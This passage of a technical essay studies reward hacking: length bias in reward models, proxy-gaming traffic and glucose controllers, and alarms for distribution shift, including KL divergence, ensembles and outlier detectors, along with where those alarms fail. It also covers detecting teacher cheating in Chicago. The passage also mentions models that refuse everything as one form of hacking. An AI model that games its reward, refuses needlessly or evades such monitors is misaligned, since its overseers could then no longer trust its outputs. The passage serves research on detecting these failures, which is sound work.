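As far as these judges could tell, training on the reward model improved answers little more than training on length alone. The judges may have preferred longer answers too, but that doesn't explain all the results in the table. In conversation, the longest of eight answers averaged 117 tokens and answers from the model trained for length averaged only 98, yet the shorter ones won more often. Training for length had evidently changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

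### A correlation with the wrong sign

A correlation between length and score doesn't show that a reward model rewards length itself, because a model that scored answers only on completeness would still give longer answers higher scores. Comparing answers within length bands doesn't solve the problem, because it attributes to length every gain that came with extra text, even if the text was useful.

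Fein and colleagues took correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had a language model expand the correct ones to an average of 477 words. They then checked how often five reward models ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the expansion. Separately, they measured the correlation between length and score on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models.

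| Reward model | Original correct solution ranked first | Expanded correct solution ranked first | Correlation of length with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The correlation is positive for all five models, but expanding an answer raised its score in only one and lowered it in the four newer ones. A company that looked only at the correlation would conclude that all five overvalue length and might penalize long answers further.

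The two measurements come from different questions. Padding is probably more of a nuisance in a simple math solution than elsewhere, so the newer models may not penalize length in general. The model that expanded the solutions may also have introduced mistakes or a wordy tone, which could explain part of the drop.

### Rewriting an answer twice

In principle, the test changes only an answer's length and measures how the score changes. The average change over many answers is the causal effect of length on the score. In practice, a language model has to do the rewriting, and it also corrects spelling, tidies the layout and smooths the tone, even when told not to.

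Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel these side effects by rewriting each answer twice:

1. Label each answer in a dataset as long or short.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to the other length and leave everything else alone.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back to the original length.
4. Score the two rewritten versions and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.
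5. Average these differences over all answers.

The calculation doesn't use the original answer. Both remaining versions have been through the rewriter, so they share its spelling and layout, and the difference between them should come from length.

Suppose a reward model gives these average scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Original | Rewritten to the other length | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
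| Long answers | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Short answers | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Comparing the original answers gives a naive estimate of 3.8 − 2.0 = 1.8 for the effect of length. Comparing each original with its single rewrite gives 3.8 − 3.6 = 0.2 for the long answers and 2.8 − 2.0 = 0.8 for the short ones, or 0.5 on average if there are equal numbers of each. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives 0.2 in both rows.

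The numbers assume that length is worth 0.2 points, tidy writing 0.6 and the extra content of the long answers 1.0. The naive estimate adds up all three. The single rewrite removes the difference in content, but the rewriter also tidied the short originals, so half of the answers gain 0.6 points for tidiness rather than length. The second rewrite removes the tidiness effect too.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after being rewritten to start with a consonant, because the rewriter had also corrected the typos, and still scored −5.6 after being rewritten to start with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, while comparing the two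 rewrites correctly gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates got worse as the share of misspelled words increased, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whatever the answer's length. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model told to lengthen an answer may well add a fact, and one told to shorten it may drop one. If the added fact were worth 0.5 points in the example, the double rewrite would give 0.7 instead of 0.2. Further rewriting would not help, because the model would still add content when lengthening and remove it when shortening. *DynaCF* (2026) avoids the rewriting model by changing answers according to fixed rules, though it has no valid altered version for some of its training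 examples.

### How much of the bias was real

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of 2024 and found a much smaller effect of length than the naive estimate. They conclude that the reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. One of the models was an attempt to remove biases, including length bias, from another. By the corrected estimate, the attempt reduced length bias less than it first appeared to, and it may have taught the model to penalize complex answers.

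Their published samples show the size of the correction. They list the scores of all three versions of eight randomly chosen answers to general questions. The naive estimate from these eight is 0.014, the single-rewrite estimate 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate 0.002, with a standard error of about 0.003. Eight answers can't establish that the effect is zero, but they do show that rewriting itself changed the scores. The four short answers averaged 0.109 as people wrote them and 0.134 after the rewriter lengthened them and then shortened them again.

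Leftover length may explain some of that increase. One short answer listed "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives, and rewriting turned this phrase into a full sentence. If the "short" versions are longer than the originals, the test compares answers that are closer in length than those in the original data, so it understates the effect of the full difference. A tester should therefore record the actual lengths and report the effect per hundred words.

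The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists verbosity among the surface features that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success. That fits the old DeBERTa model, where expanding an answer raised its chance of ranking first by 34 points. It fits the 2024 models less well, since their scores seem to have depended mostly on other features that accompany length, and the newest models may err in the opposite direction. The bias differs so much between reward models that a company has to test its own. The cost is modest. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

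A positive result shows that length affects the score, but diagnosing causal divergence also requires knowing how length affects quality. If lengthening an answer raises its score by 0.2 and experts also find the longer version more useful, the higher score is justified. The diagnosis therefore also needs gold-measure scores for the same rewritten pairs. Fein and colleagues did not need this step because a correct solution is still correct after expansion, so length alone should not push its score below that of a wrong one.

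### Reward models trained on causal rewrites

If a causal diagnosis is right, training a reward model to ignore the misleading attribute should help. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* tests this with the constructed pairs described earlier, some differing in one attribute that matters and others labeled "tie". Its method, Crome, ranked 87.8 percent of pairs correctly on the RewardBench benchmark with a 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 81.2 percent for ordinary training and 82.5 percent for an earlier data-augmentation method. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions, though its training data had not targeted any of them.

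The ties seem to matter, since every version with them was more robust than the version without them. But the evidence about length is indirect. Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning, where extra examples of good and bad content could have helped even if the original model had no bias. Accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed, and in one configuration accuracy on difficult chat questions was 3.3 points lower than with the earlier method.

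The best-of-N results also suggest that Crome picks better answers than the ordinary reward model, but they give no sign that it is especially good at resisting the rare misleading answers that turn up in larger samples. With GPT-4 as the judge, Crome's chosen answers won 28 percent of comparisons and lost 14 percent at N = 4, and won 45 percent and lost 22 percent at N = 32. The lead widens because ties become rarer. With ties excluded, Crome wins about two thirds of the time at every N.

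*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a more direct result on length. Its reward model separates features that should affect the score from those that should not. On math problems, the model's average score hardly varied with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. However, this is still only a correlation. If longer solutions tended to be better, a model that undervalued length could produce the same result. Rewriting the solutions to change only their length would show whether this model does so.

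### A penalty that moved the problem

A simpler remedy is to subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a Skywork reward model with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, using four random seeds for each.

| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
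| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a company that checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have called this a success. Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed where they were before training, which points to the penalty as the cause.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to bias substitution, in which a correction reduces the reward from one shortcut and optimization then favors another. A length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and reward models already score answers lower for including them. Fein and colleagues found that adding a phrase of uncertainty to correct answers reduced the five reward models' accuracy at ranking those answers above wrong ones by an average of 22.6 points. Overcorrection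 may also have contributed, because shorter answers leave the model less room to reason.

The diagnosis behind the penalty was doubtful. The reward model was the Llama-based Skywork model from the table above, which ranked correct math solutions lower after expansion. Its scores correlate positively with length, but at least on math it already undervalued long answers, and the penalty lowered their scores further.

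A correction can also succeed on the measure it targets and still leave a reward model biased by length. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that removes the overall relation between length and score. Across all questions, the average absolute correlation in five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the four stronger models now favored shorter answers on general questions and longer ones on math problems. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same question, and in one case its accuracy on math fell by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues had better results when they removed the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. The average absolute correlation within questions fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the choice of general answers improved for four of five models.

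Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a remedy on a fixed set of answers can't reveal whether it has removed a bias, replaced it with another or overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the reward model, the remedy and the test answers the same and varies only the language model that the company optimizes. The test results are then identical, but optimization leads to different outcomes because different shortcuts are available to different language models.

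Their solution is to optimize against the corrected reward model, by best-of-N or a short training run, and then measure quality and several other attributes, including at least length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed was measured thoroughly enough to pass this test. Twelve showed better quality after optimization and never worse, but the other attributes weren't tracked. Any of these twelve may have improved quality while also introducing a new bias.

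### Attributes nobody suspects

The rewriting test can only check an attribute that someone has named, and many remedies have the same limit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects scores for attributes chosen in advance, including length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects which attributes to correct for each new dataset, because their importance varies, but it still selects them from a predefined list.

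Crome avoids this problem by changing only the attributes that should matter and labeling pairs that differ in other ways as ties, so nobody has to list the misleading attributes. It does need a list of what makes an answer good, which a language model supplies. If that list omits something valuable, such as an honest statement of doubt, the ties may train the reward model to ignore it.

Other methods search for candidate biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, discards those that fail when the answers are changed accordingly, and groups the rest into six possible biases. Training on examples built from such findings made three reward models more resistant to bias on two benchmarks. However, a sample of 50 pairs would probably miss a bias that matters in only one answer in a thousand.

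*UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that predict which answer is preferred in RewardBench2, and it found length and formatting without being told to look for them. It analyzes the benchmark's data, not a particular reward model, so it reveals shortcuts that a model could learn. Some of these may not be shortcuts. On safety questions, for example, the strongest predictor was an apologetic refusal, but refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. Correlation alone can't show whether a reward model rewards a feature itself or something that accompanies it, so each feature still needs to be tested by intervention.

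### Ordinary and extreme lengths

Even for length, a single average effect can combine causal and extremal mechanisms. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every extra hundred words. That bonus may be about right between 100 and 200 words but far too large between 1,000 and 2,000. The reward model is wrong about the causal effect of length, but the error does harm only when optimization reaches the longer range, as in extremal divergence.

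Fein and colleagues have some evidence that the range of answer lengths tested matters. When they removed the length-related direction from the AllenAI model, scores changed by less than 10 percent for shorter answers but by up to 20 percent for long ones. A test on short answers alone would have missed the larger changes.

The double rewrite can separate the effect of lengthening short answers from that of shortening long ones, and Reber and colleagues warn that the two effects can differ substantially. A fuller test would rewrite each answer to several lengths, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, and score every version with both the reward model and the gold measure. If the gap between the two scores grows from the first added sentences, the mistake matters at ordinary lengths and the company needs a better reward model. If the gap appears only beyond the lengths in the preference data,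 a cap on length may be enough, provided the company then checks for substitution.

The early experiments show how easily the two become confused. In conversation, the model that Singhal and colleagues trained on length alone won 64 percent of comparisons with answers averaging 98 tokens. Without the KL penalty, the answers averaged 163 tokens, overshooting even the 120-token target, and won only 51 percent. Removing the penalty also allowed the model to change in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop, even though the result looks like a preference for length that is harmless up to a point and harmful beyond it. Lengthening the 98-token answers to 163 tokens and judging them again would have shown how much of the loss was due to length.

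## A simulated traffic controller and alarms for distribution shift

Testing for length requires someone to suspect it first, whereas an alarm for distribution shift goes off whenever a system's behavior becomes unfamiliar. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) proposed such alarms after some of its simulated controllers changed their behavior abruptly. The controllers were small neural networks, far simpler than today's systems, but the newer alarms for language models have the same difficulty, because unfamiliar behavior is not necessarily bad.

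### Cars that never merge

In one of the simulations, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a model of human driving, and a controller sets the acceleration of the rest. The goal is a short average commute, but the controller's reward is the average speed of all cars. Less capable controllers let cars merge, but more capable ones stopped a car on the ramp and left it there. Highway cars outnumber ramp cars and no longer had to slow down for merging traffic, so average speed rose even though traffic on the ramp had stopped.

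Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each with 10 kilometers to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 20 meters per second and arrive in 500 seconds. If it waits for an hour, the other 19 travel at 25 meters per second and arrive in 400 seconds. While those 19 are driving, the average speed across all 20 cars is 23.75 meters per second, which is higher than if the car had merged, but the average commute rises from 500 to 580 seconds.

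The proxy fails because travel time depends on 1/v, where v is a car's average speed over the trip. When all cars travel at similar speeds, raising the average of v lowers the average of 1/v. But a car that barely moves has a very large 1/v and lowers the average speed only a little. This failure is the kind of extremal divergence in which the measure is too simple. It also fits the definition of causal divergence, since blocking the ramp raises average speed in a way that does not shorten the average commute.

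Pan and colleagues varied capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, how finely the controller could choose its actions and how noisy its observations were. They tested nine flawed rewards in four environments (traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game). With five of the nine, more capable controllers earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Four showed an abrupt change, which a trend line drawn through the weaker controllers would not have predicted.

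Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies directly (a policy is the rule by which a controller chooses its actions). Their detectors measure how far an unknown policy's action probabilities differ from those of a trusted policy. The detectors, which they offered as baselines, performed poorly on the merging task described here, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.71, where 0.5 is random guessing. Across tasks, the AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.89.

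### The states a policy reaches

One possible reason is that the detectors compared actions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for comparing the states a policy reaches, such as the positions of the cars. By the definition given earlier, a proxy only has to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

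Whether average speed qualifies depends on whose driving is used to calculate the correlation. Under a model of human driving, Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between average speed and the true reward, meaning that higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in their experiments on the same task. If the correlation is negative from the start, the proxy is already bad, and there is no positive correlation for optimization to break. A company should therefore calculate the correlation on the behavior its own system starts from.

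The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain over that policy in standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Here χ² measures shift. It is the ratio of the new probability to the old, averaged over what the optimized policy does, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. If χ² is 9 instead, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may or may not have fallen. The same amount of shift can therefore be safe or doubtful, depending on how much the proxy reward rose.

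The formula uses joint probabilities of states and actions because small changes in action can add up. Suppose a controller moves a patient's glucose up or down by one unit at each step, with equal probability, and a new controller moves it up 55 percent of the time. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.005 per step. But after 1,000 steps, glucose is on average 100 units higher, which is about three standard deviations under the old controller. Similarly, in the glucose simulation, where the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

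Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by penalizing each kind of shift during training. The table gives the true reward in thousands, where higher is better.

| | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on shift in actions (χ²) | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on shift in states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −47.6 |
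| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

For glucose, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but did no better than the base policy. In traffic, it worked almost as well as the penalty on states, so the evidence for measuring states comes more from the other environments. These results also use the best penalty strength, which nobody can pick without access to the true reward.

For a chatbot that answers a single question, the two kinds of shift are the same, because the model's answer doesn't affect which question comes next. They differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps, because each command may look ordinary while the sequence leads to a state that no earlier version reached.

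### Distance from the starting model

The most common alarm for language models is the KL divergence from the starting model. Developers can compute it during training from the two models' probabilities. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to it, but it measures how much the outputs have changed, not whether the change affects quality. Suppose a model used to open its answers with one of 1,000 equally likely greetings and now always uses the same one. That change alone produces a KL divergence of 6.9, which is more than the maximum of 5.9 for best-of-1,000 sampling.

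This helps explain why the same KL divergence means different things for different optimizers. Best-of-N changes the outputs only through how their scores rank, while reinforcement learning can also drift in ways that don't affect the score. Two training runs with the same method can also differ. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a run stopped early may have less reward than another policy at the same KL divergence, so they trained each model roughly to convergence before comparing them.

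The starting model may also be the wrong reference point. The reward model's reliability depends on how far new answers are from the ones that raters compared, which often come from a different model. In one task that Eisenstein and colleagues used, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the compared answers, while the model in training was much smaller and came from another company. Even a KL divergence of zero from the starting model would not have meant that the reward model was scoring answers like those it was trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues add that a company wants its model to move away from the starting model wherever the company can be confident of an improvement.

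KL divergence is an average, so it can also stay low despite rare but extreme changes. An output that has become 1,000 times more likely contributes to KL divergence in proportion to log 1,000, or 6.9, but to χ² in proportion to 1,000. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, a KL divergence of only 0.0024 raised the average reward by 10. The same change has a χ² of about 10 million, but a company would notice this only if its sample contained one of the rare outputs.

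### Disagreement among reward models

Several reward models trained on the same data should agree on familiar answers and may differ on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can serve as an alarm. It can be measured by the standard deviation of their scores for one answer or by the correlation between their rankings. The scores need to be aligned first, because training fixes only the differences between scores for answers to the same question. Each model's scores for that question could be shifted by a different constant, which would look like disagreement.

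In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, 25 reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point for most tasks and sizes. Yet two models with different seeds for pretraining (the initial training on general text) chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty. Models that shared their pretraining and differed only in later preference training agreed more, including on answers that models with different pretraining rated poorly. Disagreement therefore increases with distribution shift, but how much depends on how the ensemble was built.

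The absence of an alarm is less informative. Every ensemble member gave high scores to the long summaries and list-formatted answers described earlier. In another task, which rewarded factual consistency, all members gave higher scores to short summaries with fewer numbers, which are harder to get wrong but less useful. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data.

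The earlier example of answer length shows how this can happen. An answer of L hundred words is worth L − 0.1L², but five reward models trained only on short answers score it as 0.9L, 0.95L, L, 1.05L and 1.1L. For a 1,000-word answer, their mean score is 10 and their standard deviation is 0.8. Subtracting the standard deviation, a common precaution, leaves a score of 9.2 for a worthless answer. The disagreement is ten times as large as at L = 1, so it might set off an alarm, but it doesn't indicate how large the error is.

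The evaluator can also miss a shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues first graded their results with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. They found more reward hacking when they used a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons.

### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers before scoring it, and an alarm can check those numbers for unusual values. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents InfoRM, a reward model built for this purpose. Its training favors keeping information in the answer that predicts the raters' preferences and discarding the rest.

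They then calculate each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's answers, which is measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between the numbers. For two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a change of 1 counts as a distance of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. An answer is an outlier if less than 1 percent of the starting model's answers would be at least that far away. The alarm is the share of outliers among the trained model's answers, which should be about 1 percent if nothing has changed.

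Miao and colleagues tested the alarm with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. When they trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The outliers were mostly answers that GPT-4 had labeled as reward hacking, while the trained model's other answers stayed close to the starting model's. So at least in these experiments, ordinary improvement did not set off the alarm.

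GPT-4 labeled the answers by checking for excessive caution, irrelevance, and long or repetitive text, so this result shows only that the alarm detects those known faults. A faulty answer that GPT-4 missed would have counted as normal. Some of the faults may also involve causal Goodhart. If raters often preferred cautious answers to dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything exploits that correlation and also becomes an outlier.

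The alarm can't simply be attached to an existing reward model. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably mark hacked answers. *InfoRM* (2024), which introduced an earlier alarm based on the distance between clusters of answers, reported the same limitation.

Miao and colleagues also subtracted the distance from the reward during training. The resulting low share of outliers is not independent evidence that this penalty worked, because training directly reduced that share. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence. On prompts about harmful requests, where some hacking had remained without the penalty, Llama 2 7B trained with it won 39 percent of comparisons and lost 16 percent. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, where GPT-4 had found no hacking, it won 28 percent and lost 24 percent.

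### Scores for atypical answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, score each best-of-N candidate by how atypical it is. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its squared error serves as the atypicality score. They subtract a multiple of this score from the reward and pick the answer with the highest result.

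The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model at N = 512. The network had seen only answers to grade-school math problems.

| | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Competition math | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed hard reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty works as a remedy, and on grade-school math it beat the reward model's best result at any N, which was 79.3 percent. But its success is weaker evidence for extremal divergence than it seems, because picking the most typical answer, with no judgment of quality, did best on two of the three test sets. Typical answers may be correct more often, in which case the penalty would help even if the reward model judged typical and atypical answers equally badly.

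Formatting may explain part of the gain. In one example, a wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. It was long-winded, but it also lacked the required final line, an omission the network could detect without evaluating the mathematics.

The network also affects which answers count as atypical. Larger versions predicted the features more accurately but worked less well as alarms, because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar answers. Yu and colleagues object that limits on the whole distribution of answers block good answers that are slightly unusual. Their own penalty applies to each answer separately, but it would still count against an original solution.

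### From alarm to diagnosis

These alarms are based on the idea that strong optimization pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the proxy breaks down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward hacking this way. An alarm can support the claim that outputs have shifted, but not that the proxy has broken down. The traffic controller trained on the true reward must also have driven differently from the base policy, since it reduced the cost by more than half. Quality can also fall while every output looks familiar, as when a model pads answers within the usual range of lengths or best-of-N uses a noisy score.

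Fresh gold labels can show whether the proxy overrates unfamiliar answers. The company could take 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers with the same proxy scores and have experts grade them without knowing which are which. Matching the scores matters because high scores partly reflect lucky errors in both groups. If both groups are equally good, the novelty was harmless. If 75 percent of the unflagged answers are acceptable but only 60 percent of the flagged ones are, a difference of about three standard errors, the proxy overrates unfamiliar answers. If both groups are much worse than their scores suggest, the main problem lies inside the familiar range, and the alarm draws attention away from it.

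Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They divide a rise in a model's errors into three parts: more of the hard cases among the familiar ones, more errors on the same kinds of case, and errors on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a reward model judges three kinds of answer (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of answer | Share in the original data | Share now | Error rate |
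|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanations | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Technical explanations | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Long lists | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The overall error rate has risen from 14 to 36 percent. To divide the increase, Cai and colleagues construct a shared distribution that weights each kind of case in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its old and new shares. The weights are 57 percent for plain explanations, 43 percent for technical ones and zero for lists, which gives an error rate of 18.6 percent. So 4.6 points of the increase come from harder familiar cases and 17.4 from unfamiliar ones. The remaining part is zero because the error rates for plain and technical explanations haven't changed. If both had risen by 15 points, it would be 15 points.

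Each part suggests a different repair. For cases that are familiar but harder, the company can give more weight to the old comparisons that resemble current answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this in stages during training, without collecting new labels. Unfamiliar cases require new comparisons. If errors have risen on the same kinds of cases, their description probably leaves out something important.

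That last part is most relevant to causal divergence, but it depends on how the company describes its answers. If the description covers only the topic, padding appears as a higher error rate on the same topics. If it also includes length, padding appears as a shift toward longer answers and looks extremal. The calculation can't show which reading is correct, so the company still has to rewrite some answers and score them again.

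An overall performance figure can also hide a failure that affects only some users or topics. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore looks for subgroups with a large drop in performance, then explains the drop. Beforehand, an expert has to set the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth finding.

All of this requires some overlap between old and new cases. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell them apart and treat the cases it can't confidently place as shared. If optimization has changed the answers so much that the classifier is always right, no shared cases remain. Reweighting the old comparisons is then useless, and the company can't tell whether the proxy's relation to quality has changed on familiar answers, because the model no longer produces any.

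## Chicago school tests: telling luck, teaching and cheating apart

Unusual behavior is easier to judge when many similar agents face the same measure at the same time. In Chicago's public schools, about 1,000 classrooms in each grade took the same exam every year. Two economists compared the classrooms to work out why scores had jumped in some of them, and the district then retested some classrooms to check their conclusions.

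The exam was the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and math. Until 1996, the district used it mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was doing. Then the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their students reached the national norm in reading, and threatened to replace the staff of schools that didn't improve. Students in grades three, six and eight also had to reach minimum scores to move up a grade.

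Scores in a classroom can jump because the students were lucky, because the teacher taught well, or because an adult changed the answer sheets. Luck is noise, and good teaching is what the district wanted. Changing the sheets is adversarial divergence by a causal route, because it raises the score without affecting what the students know.

*Rotten Apples* (2003), by the economists Jacob and Levitt, uses every answer that students in grades three to seven gave between 1993 and 2000, along with the students' earlier and later scores. The data covered more than 700,000 student-years.

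### Two signs of cheating

One sign is a jump in scores that later vanishes. Students keep at least part of what they learn, but a corrected answer sheet doesn't help them on next year's exam. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain from 0 to 1 against others in the same grade, subject and year. They did the same for those students' gains a year later, and combined the two ranks:

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

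A classroom ranked 0.95 this year whose students rank 0.10 the next year scores 1.71. If the students instead make an average gain the next year, as they might after a year with an excellent teacher, the classroom scores 1.15. A classroom that is average in both years scores 0.5.

The other sign is an improbable pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt used each student's background and other scores to estimate how likely the student was to choose each answer to each question. They then searched every classroom for the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions. Suppose ten students all get the same five questions right. If each student had a 95 percent chance on each question, this would happen about 8 percent of the time. If the questions were hard and the chance was only 30 percent, it would happen less than once in 10^26 times. This calculation treats all answers as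 independent, which isn't quite true, but Jacob and Levitt used the figures only to rank classrooms.

The ranking also used three other measures: how similar the students' answers were across the whole test, whether the similarity was concentrated in certain questions, and whether students missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

Neither a gain that vanishes the next year nor a suspicious pattern of answers is enough by itself to show cheating. A classroom that did well by luck will probably slip back the next year, and students who spent months on fractions with the same teacher may give similar answers. But there is no particular reason to expect luck to produce strange answer patterns, or good teaching to produce gains that vanish. Across most classrooms, the two signs were almost unrelated, but vanishing gains were far more common among the classrooms with the most suspicious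 answers.

Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate how many classrooms cheated. If the two signs were unrelated, 0.25 percent of classrooms (5 percent of 5 percent) would be in the top 5 percent on both. In Chicago, more than 1 percent were. The signs are slightly related even in honest classrooms, so Jacob and Levitt measured that relation where answers were only moderately unusual and assumed it stayed the same at the top. They estimated that adults cheated in 1.1 to 2.1 percent of classrooms on any one test, depending on the cutoffs, and in 3.4 to 5.6 percent on at least one of the year's four tests. The method doesn't show which classrooms cheated, because two or three honest ones in every thousand would pass both 5 percent cutoffs by chance.

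In simulations, the method missed many cheats but flagged few good teachers. When Jacob and Levitt corrected six consecutive answers for half of a class, the method detected the cheating in just under 60 percent of cases, but the rate fell to 34 percent when they scattered the corrections. They also simulated a good teacher who raised scores by the same amount, mostly on easier questions, and whose students kept some of the gain. The method flagged that teacher only 2 percent of the time. It flagged none of the simulated classrooms made up of randomly chosen students.

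### The response to incentives

Suspected cheating varied with the stakes, which should not happen if it were only luck. In classrooms with earlier scores one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the rate of suspected cheating by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, compared with a rate of 1.1 percent across all classrooms. In classrooms one standard deviation above average, where neither policy posed much of a threat, the rate did not change significantly.

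Suspected cheating also varied with opportunity. It was 65 percent less common in classrooms that combined two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers to cheat, and about 50 percent more common where teachers supervised their own students' exams.

This is strong evidence against luck, but incentives can also make teachers work harder or drill their students for the exam. Only the answer patterns are specific evidence of tampering.

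### The retest

In 2002 the district invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Three to four weeks after the original exam, specially trained staff gave the students a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets closely. The following year's scores did not exist yet, so Jacob and Levitt had to select classrooms by their 2002 gains and answer patterns.

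The table shows the average changes in points. A typical student gains about 15 points a year.

| Classrooms | Number | Original gain, reading | Original gain, math | Change on retest, reading | Change on retest, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | 30.0 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| No large gain, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | 17.3 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip about cheating | 4 | 26.2 | not retested | −6.8 | not retested |
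| Large gain, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | 28.8 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | 14.5 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

Staff told the students that the retest would not affect them, so some may have tried less hard. The randomly chosen classrooms show that lower effort reduced scores by about 2 points at most, unless something else raised them at the same time.

Scores raised by luck fall on a retest, as they do with reward models, but so do scores raised by cheating. Retesting only the suspected classrooms therefore could not have separated the two. The 17 classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all of their gains when retested, so luck can't have contributed much to those gains.

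The suspected classrooms' larger original reading gains account for less than 2 of the 16.2 points. Those gains were about 8 points larger, so luck may have inflated them more, but when Jacob and Levitt compared all the retested classrooms, each extra point of original gain went with only about 0.2 points of extra loss.

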